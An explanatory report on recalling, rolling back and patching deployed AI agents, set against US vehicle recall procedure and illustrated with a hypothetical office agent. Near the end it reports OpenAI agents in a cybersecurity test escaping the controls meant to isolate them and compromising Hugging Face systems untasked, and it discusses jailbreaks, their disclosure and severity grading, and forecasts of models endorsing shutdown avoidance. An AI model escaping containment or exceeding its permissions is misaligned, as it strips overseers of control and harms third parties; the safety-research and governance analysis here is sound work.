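# Recalling and Remotely Patching AI Agents After Deployment

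## What can be changed in an AI agent after release

An AI agent is an AI system that acts through tools. It may run code, send messages, pay bills or drive a car, whereas a simple chatbot only answers questions. Firms keep changing their agents after release, mostly to add features or cut costs, but sometimes because a widely used agent has turned out to behave dangerously. Someone must then decide whether to stop, limit or repair the agent, and afterwards show that the danger is gone. Carmakers have long done similar work under vehicle recall rules, and many now deliver the repair as an over-the-air (OTA) update, a software change sent to the vehicle over a network.

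What a firm can do about a dangerous agent depends on what the agent consists of and who holds each part. The developer is the firm that trains the model or builds the agent. The deployer is the organisation that puts the agent to use, often a customer of the developer. The fleet is all the running copies of the agent, whoever operates them.

A hypothetical office agent reads a company's email, keeps its calendars, files documents and pays routine invoices. Its copies handle 40 million tasks a day, with 30 million running on the developer's own servers, 8 million on a cloud firm's servers and 2 million on the machines of customers who downloaded the agent. When two contacts share a name, the agent occasionally sends a confidential attachment to the wrong one. This fault occurs in one task in a million, or 40 times a day.

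### The parts of a deployed agent

An AI agent is built around a language model, which takes in text and produces text. On its own, the model can write a request to send an email but cannot send it. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) gives the common formula that an agent is a model plus a harness. The harness is the software that calls the model, carries out its requests and determines when to stop.

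The model's weights are the numbers set during training, often many billions of them. The developer usually holds them, and sometimes a cloud firm also runs a copy. They are the slowest part to change, because a new behaviour requires more training and then more testing. The developer can quickly restore the previous weights if it has kept the old file.

The system prompt is the set of standing instructions that the model receives with each request. The agent's developer writes it, and a deployer may add its own instructions. On a hosted service, an engineer can change the prompt within minutes and restore the old wording just as easily. Hugging Face points out that a mistake in the prompt can be fixed by editing the text and redeploying, without the retraining that a mistake in training requires.

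The model may run alongside classifiers, which are smaller models that check requests or outputs and block or reroute the ones they flag. The developer normally trains them, and whoever hosts the model runs them. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, serves Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 with classifiers that block some requests about cybersecurity and biology. An operator can quickly tighten or loosen a classifier and can undo the change, but the classifier needs further training to recognise a new kind of request.

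Tools and permissions determine which systems the agent can use. For the office agent, these are the mail server, the calendar, the document store and the payment system. They often belong to someone else, and *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) treats the coordinating software, the language model and the tools as services from separate parties. An administrator can revoke a permission at once and grant it again later.

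Stored memory is what the agent keeps from one session to the next, such as a note that "Anna" means Anna in accounts. It sits in a database that belongs to the developer, the cloud customer or the user. Deleting a bad record takes seconds, but finding it may take far longer, and restoring the memory to an earlier state requires a saved snapshot.

The last part is the client software, the app or plug-in on the user's machine. The developer writes it, but a new version has no effect until the machine installs it. If that version is faulty, the developer has to publish another and wait for the machine to install that one too.

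An agent can get worse while its weights stay the same, as Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, did in spring 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces users' complaints to three changes. On 4 March the company lowered the default for how much the model reasons before it answers, then reversed this on 7 April. On 26 March it shipped a change meant to clear old reasoning once, after an idle hour. A bug cleared it at every turn for the rest of the session instead, so the agent kept working with less and less record of its reasons. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April. On 16 April it added a line to the system prompt that capped the length of answers, then removed it four days later when a wider set of tests showed a 3% drop on one of them. Customers who called the models directly through Anthropic's programming interface (API) were not affected. All three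 repairs were simple edits, but finding and confirming the cause of the second fault took more than a week.

None of these repairs undoes what an agent has already done. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of 435 works on agents with lasting memory, counts three operations as rollback: reverting a stored fact, compensating for a half-finished task, and undoing an effect outside the agent, such as a payment or a deletion. Only 27 of the works offer any of them, and ways to undo outside effects are the scarcest. The survey's count covers research, so it is weak evidence about commercial products, but the distinction applies to those too. If the office agent's developer restored last month's version, every misdirected attachment would still be in the wrong inbox. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) proposes standard procedures for undoing agents' actions, but notes that checking and approving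 the requests could take a lot of labour.

### Three kinds of deployment

When the developer hosts the agent, users reach it over a network and most of its parts stay on the developer's servers. The developer can change the weights, prompt and classifiers for all users with a single decision.

A cloud firm or an integrator (a company that builds someone else's model into its own product) may run the agent instead. Amazon sells Anthropic's models in two ways. In the first, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform on AWS*, the customer signs in and pays through Amazon, but Anthropic operates the servers, sets the usage limits and typically releases features on the same day as on its own service. In the second, Amazon Bedrock, Amazon operates the servers, sets the limits and releases features on its own schedule. Anthropic's staff have no access to the machines that run the model there, according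 to Anthropic's *Claude in Amazon Bedrock (bedrock-mantle)*, and Bedrock lacks several tools that Anthropic runs for its direct customers, including web search, code execution and automatic fallback to another model. Customers who want a fallback have to build it into their own software.

Amazon also monitors how customers use the model. For Claude Fable 5, it keeps all traffic for up to 30 days, with an exception for some eligible customers, and its own staff may review what the classifiers flag. Amazon does not share the content with the model's developer, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, and Amazon can suspend customers who break the terms. The developer may therefore learn of a fault only when a customer or the cloud provider reports it, and it needs the provider's help to act. When Anthropic withdrew Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 after a US government order, it asked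 Amazon to revoke access, as Reuters reported in *AWS- Anthropic Has Asked Us To Revoke Access To Claude Fable 5*. Even routine fixes can reach different cloud platforms at different times. Anthropic's fix for misrouted requests was complete on Google's cloud on September 16, 2025, and on Amazon's on September 18, according to the timeline in FAUN.dev's *Anthropic Unveils Three Infrastructure Bugs Behind Claude's Performance Issues*.

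Users can also run an agent themselves from downloaded code or weights. When a model is open-weight, anyone can download and run its trained parameters, and its maker cannot technically control the copies. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), an early plan for responding to dangerous models after release, excludes open models because its proposed restrictions would be largely unenforceable on them.

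For the office agent, the developer's reach looks like this:

| Part | On the developer's servers (30 million tasks a day) | On the cloud firm's servers (8 million) | On the customer's machines (2 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Developer replaces them directly | Developer supplies a new version; cloud firm installs it | Customer keeps the old copy until it chooses to replace it |
| System prompt | Developer edits it | Customer edits it, on the developer's advice | Customer edits it |
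| Classifiers | Developer adjusts them | Developer supplies them; cloud firm runs them | Customer can remove them |
| Tools and permissions | Developer can disconnect any tool; customer's administrator can too | Customer's administrator controls them | Customer controls them |
| Stored memory | Developer can search and correct it, if the contract allows | In the customer's cloud account, out of the developer's reach | On the customer's disks, out of the developer's reach |
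| Client software | Developer publishes an update and can refuse connections from old versions | Developer publishes an update; customer installs it | Developer publishes an update; customer may ignore it |

In practice, the party that can fix a fault is not always the one that caused it. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), an analysis of EU law, argues that some risks, such as a model reproducing sensitive training data, are best dealt with once, in the model. Others arise only when someone combines the model with particular tools in a particular setting, and the model's maker cannot fully foresee them. The office agent's fault could be of either kind. The model may mix up people with the same name, or one customer's address book may return only the first match. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) adds that good work in one place may not make up for carelessness in another. For example, a well-trained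 model can still do damage if the deployer grants it broad permissions.

### Recall, withdrawal, rollback, patch and interim restriction

A patch is a change to a deployed system meant to remove a specific fault. For the office agent, it might be a new instruction in the system prompt to ask whenever two contacts share a name. A rollback replaces the current version with an earlier one, which can involve much more than restoring the old prompt. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) lists the earlier configuration, the matching tool versions, the routing of requests and, if the newer version altered stored memory, a snapshot of that memory.

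An interim restriction limits what a system may do while the developer prepares the remedy. O'Brien and colleagues describe options ranging from blocking particular users or capping the number of requests to switching off a feature or banning high-stakes uses. A withdrawal ends access to the model or agent, temporarily or permanently.

A recall is a legal status rather than a type of software change. It is a formal declaration that a product has a safety defect, and it creates a duty to remedy every affected unit, by whatever method. *Over-the-air updates and regulatory recalls* (Smith, 2024) explains that under the American rule for vehicles, a carmaker's software update is a recall only if it fixes a safety problem, regardless of how the update is delivered. In 2024, manufacturers carried out 24 recalls over the air, covering almost 6.8 million vehicles, nearly a quarter of all those recalled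 that year (Raviv, *Over-the-Air Recalls Carry Legal Risks for Auto Manufacturers*).

A defect is no less dangerous because it is easy to repair, and a recall carries duties that an ordinary update does not. The manufacturer must notify the regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which publishes the recall. It must then report on progress and write to every owner, even if the new software is already in the car. If the office agent were patched silently, it would stop misdirecting files, but the people whose files had already gone astray might never find out. When NHTSA applied the term "recall" to a software update for 1.1 million Teslas, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, called the terminology "outdated & inaccurate", as InsideEVs' *Elon Musk Says NHTSA Needs To Stop Calling OTA Updates Recalls* reported. Owners who read "recall" may indeed expect a trip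 to the workshop, so Smith suggests speaking of "physical" and "virtual" recalls.

European law uses two of these words differently. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines a recall under the EU's AI Act as any measure to get an AI system back from deployers, take it out of service or disable it, and a withdrawal as any measure to keep a system that is still in the supply chain from reaching the market. A patch that left the office agent running would therefore not be a recall. Cutting off existing customers would be, though most people would call that a withdrawal.

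### A fault that every copy shares

All copies of the office agent run the same weights, so a fault in the weights is in every copy from the first day, whether or not it has shown itself. In cars, by contrast, whether a worn brake hose fails depends on age, climate and mileage. The agent's fault appears in one task in a million, so a tester who ran 10,000 typical tasks before release had about a 1% chance of seeing it, while the fleet runs into it every 36 minutes on average. If no two people in the tester's sample address book shared a name, more tests of the same kind would not have revealed the fault. The Claude Code bug of March 2026 got past human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test, partly because it appeared only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour.

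Copies of the same agent can differ, which makes faults harder to diagnose. Anthropic runs its models on three makes of chip, and in August and September 2025 three overlapping bugs in the surrounding software produced different symptoms on different platforms at different rates (InfoQ, *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues*, 2025). One of the bugs affected 16% of requests to one model in its worst hour. Agents that keep learning after deployment can also grow apart. *Architecting AgentOps Needs CHANGE* (2026) describes two hypothetical customer-service agents at the same online shop, one of which comes to favour efficiency and the other empathy, until their recommendations conflict. A customer's complaint may therefore be valid even if the developer cannot reproduce the problem on its own servers.

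Because the copies share so much, one change can fix nearly all of them. Smith expects virtual recalls to approach 100% completion, while recalls that need a workshop visit normally leave a large share of the defects unrepaired. A bad change spreads just as widely. Suppose the new instruction to ask about shared names also makes the office agent stall in one task in a thousand, because it waits for an answer during overnight invoice runs. Across the whole fleet, the change would stall 40,000 tasks a day to prevent 40 misdirected files. The stalls may well be the lesser harm, but whoever approves the change needs to know about them first.

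### The order of the work

The work runs in six steps, though under pressure they overlap. A firm may have to restrict an agent before it has finished deciding how serious the fault is. Smith expects remote updates to turn choices that once took carmakers weeks into choices they must make in seconds: whether to disable a feature, run it in a reduced mode or leave it on until a fix is ready. For the office agent the steps would be these:

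1. Decide whether 40 misdirected files a day call for action, and whether the developer must report them to a regulator.
2. Contain the harm, for instance by requiring a person to approve every attachment while engineers look for the cause.
3. Fix the fault, by rollback, new instructions, a classifier or retraining.
4. Release the fix to a small share of the fleet first and widen it if nothing goes wrong, a method called staged release.
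5. Reach the remaining copies. Until the cloud firm and the self-hosting customers act, a quarter of the fleet's tasks still run on the old version, and about ten files a day still go to the wrong person.
6. Verify that the fault has gone and that the fix has not brought a new one. The means of checking need thought at the start: Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, in *AI Kill Switches*, put the question of how to evaluate and verify an intervention among those that officials may need to answer when they order an emergency shutdown.

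## How a vehicle recall works

The National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966 and three sets of federal regulations govern American vehicle recalls. Part 573 covers manufacturers' reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), Part 577 covers their notices to owners, and Part 579 covers the early-warning data they must submit. NHTSA does not approve vehicles before manufacture, as the Congressional Research Service's *Motor Vehicle Safety* explains, so it deals with most dangerous designs after the cars are on the road. In 2025 it oversaw nearly 900 recalls covering more than 29 million vehicles, according to a report by the Chinese motoring news outlet 网通社, *美国NHTSA推进车辆召回机制改革，将OTA升级作为提升修复率核心路径* (2026).

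### From a suspected fault to a repair

A defect calls for a recall when it creates an unreasonable risk to safety. The law sets no failure rate at which a risk becomes unreasonable. *Vehicle Safety* (2024), a Government Accountability Office report to Congress, gives both wiring that may cause a fire and windscreen wipers that do not work properly as examples of safety defects. A vehicle that does not meet a federal safety standard also needs a recall. A manufacturer that thinks a defect is too minor to affect safety can apply for an exemption, but NHTSA must first publish a notice and let interested parties comment.

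The first sign of a defect may come from manufacturers' own records. NHTSA's *Reporting of Information and Documents About Potential Defects* (2002) requires them to send in early-warning data, such as claims about deaths and injuries, warranty claims and complaints. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Reporting of Information and Communications About Potential Defects* sets separate duties for makers of 5,000 or more light vehicles a year. For early-warning reports, the same part of the Code requires a firm to search only the records it keeps in the usual course of business, so a firm that logs few complaints has few to report.

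If the data or drivers' complaints suggest a safety defect, NHTSA's defects office usually opens a preliminary evaluation. It may follow with an engineering analysis, which involves closer testing and more requests for data, and then ask the manufacturer to recall the vehicles. Most manufacturers declare the recall themselves, either when asked or well before then.

Under the U.S. Code's *Notification of defects and noncompliance*, the manufacturer's duty begins when it learns of a defect and "decides in good faith" that the defect is related to safety. It then has five working days to report to NHTSA and risks civil penalties if it is late. The report identifies the product, summarises the problem and sets out the plan for a free remedy. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Defect and Noncompliance Responsibility and Reports* lets the manufacturer send details later if it does not have them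 by then. The limit is at least as old as *FMVSR Interpretation*, in which Carter (1971) answered a truck maker that wanted 15 days. But the five days start only when the company makes its decision, so it can spend months deciding whether a fault concerns safety before they begin.

The manufacturer must notify owners within 60 days of its report to NHTSA. Regulations set this deadline, while the U.S. Code requires only "a reasonable time". The manufacturer sends the notice by first-class mail and must give NHTSA a draft at least five days beforehand. Under the Code of Federal Regulations as it stood in February 2026, the envelope must carry the words "SAFETY RECALL NOTICE" in capitals larger than the address. The letter describes the defect and the risk, how and from what date the owner can get the free remedy, and how to complain to NHTSA if the dealer does not provide it. In January 2025,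 NHTSA proposed that manufacturers also notify owners electronically (Federal Register, 2025), but this was still a proposal in April 2026.

Neither the report nor the letter has to wait for a remedy. If the remedy isn't ready, owners get an interim letter and then a second one when it is. Waymo, the robotaxi company, reported on 1 May 2026 that its cars might drive into standing water on faster roads. It had already tightened the weather limits on their operation and updated their maps, but was still working on the final fix. NHTSA's reply, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), told Waymo to describe that fix in an amended report.

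The manufacturer pays for the remedy and reports how many vehicles have received it, quarterly for eight consecutive quarters and then annually for three years. The first report is due within 30 days of the end of the quarter in which the manufacturer notified owners. If too few owners bring their vehicles in after a second notice, NHTSA can order more notices.

A manufacturer may also refuse to recall. NHTSA, acting for the Secretary of Transportation, can then make an initial decision that a defect exists, send the manufacturer the information behind it and publish a notice. The manufacturer may argue that there is no defect or that the defect does not affect safety, and any interested person may also present arguments. NHTSA must give them this opportunity before it can make a final decision and order the manufacturer to notify owners and remedy the defect. If the manufacturer contests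 the order in court, NHTSA can require a provisional notice under the U.S. Code's *Provisional notification and civil actions to enforce*. Owners then learn, before the court rules, that NHTSA has found a defect and that the manufacturer disputes it.

### Why an over-the-air fix is still a recall

An over-the-air fix counts as a recall because the duties of notification and remedy arise once a safety defect is found, however it is fixed. The section of the statute that creates these duties does not use the word "recall". Waymo filed a recall in December 2025 for robotaxis that had driven past stopped school buses, although all 3,067 already had the corrected software, according to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). It sent no owner letters because it owned every car.

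Musk called the word "recall" outdated and inaccurate, and Tesla's objection to it has some force because the letter can arrive after the danger has passed. In 2024, 网通社 reported, Tesla corrected the tyre-pressure monitoring of about 700,000 cars with an update before the formal recall notice, so owners could receive a safety warning about a fault their cars no longer had. Owners who get enough of these letters might start to ignore them, including one that tells them to stop driving.

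NHTSA's head, Jonathan Morrison, said in November 2026 that the agency oversees over-the-air recalls like any other recalls but is exploring more flexible ways to notify owners. The agency set 5 December as the deadline for public comments. In its monitoring, it classes every recall with an over-the-air remedy as high-risk, along with recalls of air bags and recalls of more than 150,000 light vehicles, according to its *Report on Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2025).

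The case for keeping the duties seems stronger than that for keeping the word "recall". Without a filing, the public would have no official description of what was wrong, and NHTSA would have no progress figures to question if the update failed on some cars. Using Smith's labels, "physical" and "virtual" recall, would address much of Tesla's complaint with little downside. The wording on the envelope comes from a regulation, so NHTSA could probably change it without Congress.

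### How many vehicles get the repair

NHTSA calculates a completion rate for each recall:

completion rate = vehicles remedied ÷ (vehicles recalled − vehicles exported, stolen, scrapped or otherwise unreachable) × 100

A vehicle counts as remedied if a dealer inspects it and finds that it needs no repair. Manufacturers also subtract scrapped and exported vehicles from the total before calculating the completion rate. If a manufacturer recalls 100,000 cars, repairs 58,500 and subtracts 10,000, its completion rate is 65%, although it has repaired only 58.5% of the cars it recalled. NHTSA says it cannot independently verify either the repairs or the deductions. Its *Improving Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2026) adds that one industry source found as many as half of the vehicles in transit wrongly marked as unreachable, an error that makes a recall look more complete than it is.

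The published averages for all remedies, most of which need a workshop visit, lie between 61% and 69%:

- Major manufacturers had repaired 61% of the light vehicles they recalled between 2010 and 2022 by the fifth quarter of reporting, according to NHTSA's 2025 report. The yearly figure ranged from 52% for 2015 to 69% for 2022.
- NHTSA's 2026 report gives 65.8% for vehicle recalls that began between 2012 and 2022.
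- GAO cites a 2021 NHTSA figure of 69% for passenger vehicles recalled in 2018, counted 15 months after a remedy became available.

The three figures cover different vehicles and years, so they do not show a trend. If the 29 million vehicles recalled in 2025 were repaired at the average rate of 65.8%, about 10 million would still have the defect after five quarters.

There is less evidence on completion rates for over-the-air recalls. NHTSA officials told GAO that the rates were "very high" because owners have to do so little, and Morrison made the same point in 2026, but neither gave a percentage. Smith's figure of nearly 100% is a forecast. Waymo reported a 100% rate, but for a fleet it owns and maintains itself, which is a much easier case than millions of private cars.

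A car's age is the strongest predictor of whether it goes unrepaired after a recall. Historically, around 87% of recalled newer cars have been repaired, partly because their owners still visit the dealer for servicing and warranty work. Older cars change hands and their owners move, so recall letters go to the wrong address. In older recalls, up to 30% of the unrepaired vehicles have a new owner or a new address each year. One manufacturer found that about 45% of owners with open recalls might not be receiving its notices.

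Delay also reduces the share of vehicles that get repaired. When manufacturers announced a remedy within 60 days of reporting the defect, about 80% of vehicles received it, compared with about 50% when the remedy took a year. In surveys, about 40% of owners gave inconvenience as their main reason for skipping the repair. Others misunderstood the danger. Takata's defective air bags, the subject of the largest recall in American history, can explode and throw shrapnel into the cabin, but many owners thought they might only fail to inflate.

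NHTSA cannot force an owner to accept a free repair. Federal law bars dealers from selling new cars with open recalls and rental firms from renting them out, but dealers may sell used cars with open recalls. Australia temporarily banned the registration of cars with unrepaired Takata air bags and reached 99.9% completion. EconoTimes' *Takata Fund Trustee Urges States To Require Recall Completion* reported that on 1 December 2026 the trustee of a Takata compensation fund urged American states and territories to require recall repairs at registration, inspection and change of ownership.

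An over-the-air update removes the trip to the dealer and the wait for parts, and it reaches the car no matter who owns it now. The manufacturer still needs time to find and write the fix. Waymo's flooding recall began without a fix, even though the company could update every car remotely.

### What carries over to AI agents

The whole procedure already applies to agents that drive cars, such as Waymo's. The United States has no comparable general statute for an agent like the hypothetical office agent, but much of the procedure would transfer without much difficulty. A developer could file a written description of the defect within days, warn customers before the remedy is ready, repair the agent free of charge and report progress for a fixed period. It could also have the right to contest a regulator's finding, and customers could receive a provisional notice in the meantime.

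The five-day clock would have the same weakness if it were applied to AI agents. It would never start if the developer never formally decided that misdirected attachments were a safety matter. Early-warning data could partly make up for this, since the developer can keep detailed records of the copies it hosts, but it may have no records for downloaded copies.

The owner list is harder to reproduce for agents. American states register cars, and manufacturers buy that data to find the owners, but nobody registers copies of an agent. Vehicle notices also go only to owners, purchasers and dealers, which makes sense when the people most at risk are usually in the car. The office agent mostly harms people outside the office, such as the client whose contract was sent to a stranger, and a notice sent only to the customer would not reach them.

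Responsibility for fixing an AI agent is also less concentrated than responsibility for fixing a car. A carmaker has to remedy defects in the cars it sells, even if the faulty part came from a supplier. An agent's developer may be unable to correct a deployer's permissions or a customer's address book.

NHTSA's formula can also overstate completion for agents. Suppose the office agent's developer and the cloud firm both install a working patch. The completion rate, measured by tasks, is 38 million out of 40 million, or 95%. If the developer then deducts the downloaded copies as unreachable, as a carmaker deducts scrapped cars, the rate rises to 100%. But unlike scrapped cars, which can no longer hurt anyone, the downloaded copies would keep sending about two files a day to the wrong person.

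| | Cars in the United States | AI agents such as the office agent |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds the list of units | States register vehicles; manufacturers buy the data and add dealers' records | The developer for copies it hosts; the cloud firm for copies on its servers; often nobody for downloaded copies |
| Who owns them | Mostly private owners and businesses; Waymo owns its robotaxis | The developer or cloud firm runs hosted copies; customers control downloaded ones |
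| What counts as a defect | A fault that creates an unreasonable risk to safety; breaches of federal standards also require a recall | No general definition in US law; mostly the developer's own judgement and its contracts |
| Who pays | The manufacturer pays for the remedy; the owner loses time | Depends on the contract; customers usually bear the work of updating their own copies |
| How completion is counted | Vehicles remedied, divided by those recalled and still reachable | No standard method; possible measures are the share of copies, customers or tasks on the corrected version |
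| Who can compel action | NHTSA can order the manufacturer to act, but cannot force owners to accept the repair | The developer can impose a fix on copies it hosts; governments have intervened case by case, as with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 |

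## Deciding when a behaviour calls for action and a report

No American regulator collects early-warning data on agents like the office agent the way NHTSA does on cars, so the developer must notice a dangerous behaviour itself or hear of it from someone else. The developer then has to estimate how often the behaviour occurs and how much harm it does, and find out whether the law sets a deadline for reporting it.

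### How a fault comes to light

Users often notice a problem first, as they did with Claude Code in spring 2026, but they can only report what they see. When the office agent sends a contract to the wrong Anna, the sender sees a finished task, and the stranger who receives the file may delete it. If one misdirected file in five led to a complaint, the developer would get eight a day. These would arrive among all the other complaints about a service that handles 40 million tasks daily, and staff might need weeks to see that the eight had a common cause.

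The developer can also search the logs of the copies it hosts. O'Brien and colleagues recommend a dedicated team for this, modelled on the security operations centres where staff watch company networks around the clock, with thresholds for action set in advance. They list data overload among the obstacles. A monitor that wrongly flagged one task in a thousand would raise 40,000 false alarms a day. If it also caught every misdirected file, only 40 of its 40,040 alarms would be real. Staff could not read them all, but a random sample of 10,000 alarms would contain about ten real cases, enough for a rough estimate of the rate.

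Outside researchers find faults that neither users nor monitors are looking for, especially jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model to get past its safeguards, but they often have nobody to tell. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, write that only OpenAI and Anthropic offer any concrete route for reporting jailbreaks, while Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI, then called xAI, about a jailbreak that produced step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and got only an automated reply. The programmes that do cover weapons-related jailbreaks bind researchers to secrecy even after the developer has fixed the problem. But Anthropic's newer programme for cybersecurity jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 lets anyone submit a finding without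 a secrecy agreement, publish it once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, and tell other affected firms.

Sometimes a government learns of a problem and acts before the developer has fixed it. The June 2026 order against Claude Fable 5 followed a report by Amazon researchers on a way around the model's safeguards. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic promised to notify the appropriate officials quickly of significant jailbreaks and to share its new safeguards for independent testing.

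### Estimating the rate

Suppose the office agent has a second, rarer fault. In one task in 2 million, it permanently deletes a shared folder that someone asked it to tidy. Across the fleet, that makes 20 deletions a day:

40,000,000 × 1/2,000,000 = 20

A tester would struggle to find this fault before release. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of *n* clean tasks in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which for small *p* is very close to e^(−*pn*). The highest rate that still leaves a 5% chance of seeing no fault at all is the one for which

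e^(−*pn*) = 0.05, so *pn* ≈ 3 and *p* ≈ 3/*n*

Under the statistical rule of three, the 95% upper bound on an event's rate is about 3/*n* after *n* trials without the event. The tester therefore needs about 6 million clean trials to rule out a rate of one in 2 million. A tester who stopped after 10,000 clean trials could rule out only rates above three in 10,000, and at that rate the fleet would delete 12,000 folders a day.

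The fleet completes 6 million tasks in under four hours, so live use produces trials far faster than any test laboratory, though at the customers' risk. A live task counts as clean only if someone would have noticed a deletion. If customers notice and report one deletion in ten, 6 million tasks without a complaint count as only 600,000 trials, and the upper bound on the deletion rate rises to one in 200,000.

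Once complaints arrive, the same reasoning gives a range for the number of deletions. Say the developer receives four complaints about missing folders in a day and believes that customers report one deletion in five. Its best estimate is 20 deletions, but four complaints in a day could come from a long-run average anywhere from 1.1 to 10.2 a day, so the true figure could lie between about 5 and 51. The real uncertainty is wider still, because the reporting share is usually a guess.

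The rule of three also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. Running one task 10,000 times doesn't amount to 10,000 trials of the agent's ordinary work. A tester who knows what triggers a fault needs far fewer trials. If the agent deletes a folder only when it contains a shortcut to another folder, and one task in a thousand involves such a folder, the rate among those tasks is one in 2,000, so 6,000 clean trials on such folders would be enough to rule out that rate.

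### Forecasting faults that no test has shown

Developers would like to know about a rare behaviour before it first occurs. A model can give different answers to the same query, so a query that produced a safe answer in one test may produce a dangerous one in 1% of attempts, or in one attempt in a million. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call this rate the query's elicitation probability in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. Testers can use it to rank queries by risk even when none of them has yet produced a bad answer.

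Their method measures this probability for each query in a small test set and estimates how the largest values grow as the set gets bigger. It converts each probability *p* into a score, −log(−log *p*), and fits a straight line to the ten highest scores, plotted against the logarithm of the number of queries. Extreme value theory, the statistics of record floods and similar events, predicts such a line under fairly general conditions. The tester then extends the line to the number of queries expected after release.

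As an invented example, suppose the riskiest query in 100 has an elicitation probability of one in a million, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a probability of one in a thousand. On the straight line, each tenfold increase in queries raises the highest probability to its square root. The riskiest query in 10,000 would therefore produce the bad answer about 3% of the time, and the riskiest in 100,000 about 18% of the time. A test that sampled one answer to each of 1,000 queries would probably have found no bad answers.

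Jones and colleagues tested the method on Anthropic models from 2024. They generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, made forecasts from as few as 100 queries, and compared the forecasts with results for up to 90,000. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk of misuse at 90,000, 86% of the forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true risk. Across all the settings in their main test of the riskiest query, 72% did. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that extrapolated from average behaviour. This advantage is important because an underestimate may lead a firm to release something it should have held back.

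In another experiment, which involved no attacker, the researchers gave a model 100,000 different system prompts, for work such as sales or medicine, and asked it multiple-choice questions about gaining power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. The forecasts were again more accurate than the simpler method's, but they were forecasts of questionnaire answers, which are quite different from actions such as deleting a folder.

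A factor of ten either way is a wide margin for the office agent, since a forecast of 20 deletions a day could mean two or 200. The method also assumes that future queries resemble those in the test. The largest simulated deployments had 500,000 queries, which the office agent handles in about 18 minutes. The method seems more useful for deciding where to look harder than for ruling out a fault.

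*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) tries to measure the individual probabilities with less computation. It applies adaptive rare-event sampling to a model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while processing text. Such methods generally reach a rare event through a series of more common stages. If each of six stages follows from the one before in one case in ten, the final event has a probability of one in a million, but the tester can estimate it from the one-in-ten stages without waiting for the event to occur by chance. The resulting estimates could be used in the forecasts of Jones and colleagues.

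### Grading the severity

What to do depends on how serious the harm is as well as how often the behaviour occurs. Twenty deleted folders a day would be a nuisance if every customer kept backups, but a disaster if one of the folders held a hospital's medication lists.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) grades recalls by the harm a product could do, under Part 7 of its regulations:

- **Class I:** there is a reasonable probability that the product will cause serious harm to health or death.
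- **Class II:** the product may cause temporary or medically reversible harm, or the probability of serious harm is remote.
- **Class III:** the product is not likely to cause any harm to health.

FDA scientists consider, among other things, whether anyone has already been hurt and which groups are most at risk, such as children or surgical patients. Applied to office work, these criteria would make the deletion fault Class II for a customer with backups and could make it Class I for the hospital. A developer that sells to both would do well to use the hospital's grade.

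The FDA's definitions do not include the number of people who use the product. This is a problem for agents, because a probability that is remote for each task can be a near certainty across the fleet. Any one task has a one in 2 million chance of deleting a folder, but the chance that the fleet goes a day without a deletion is about one in 500 million. A developer therefore needs to grade the harm from one event separately from the expected number of events.

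Anthropic announced on 30 June 2026 that it was drafting a severity framework for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The proposal has four criteria: capability gain (how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools), breadth (how many kinds of attack it works for), ease of weaponisation (how little effort it takes to turn the technique into an attack) and discoverability (how easily an attacker could obtain it). Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* describes the proposal as explicitly modelled on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to rate flaws in ordinary software.

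Days later Anthropic published a draft scale, Cyber Jailbreak Severity, which runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. The assessor adds up the scores on the four criteria to get a provisional level. The assessor can then use judgement to raise that level, for instance if the developer has no quick way to block the technique, but can never lower it. A jailbreak with zero capability gain is rated CJS-0 without further scoring. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw just before then would have been severe, but it would score zero today because every scanner already detects Log4Shell.

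The idea has since spread beyond the original partners. Barton-Cooper and Gleave supported the draft in August and urged other developers to join in, for biological and other catastrophic risks as well as cybersecurity. In November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, proposed its own CVSS-style rating (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*). It covers capability gains, scope and ease of deployment, so it is close to the June proposal. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also point out that developers now grade reports about their own models, often by unpublished rules, and have a reason to grade low. A common scale would help with this problem.

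None of this was designed for faults that need no attacker, and the draft scale handles them badly. The office agent's deletions give nobody a new capability, so they score CJS-0, even though 20 folders disappear every day. A far more serious case would also be hard to place on the scale. *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes how OpenAI's agents, running with reduced safeguards in a cybersecurity test, got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. The agents' skills mattered a great deal, but the scale rates jailbreaks and this case didn't involve one.

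A developer could keep the four criteria for accidental faults if it changed the question behind each one:

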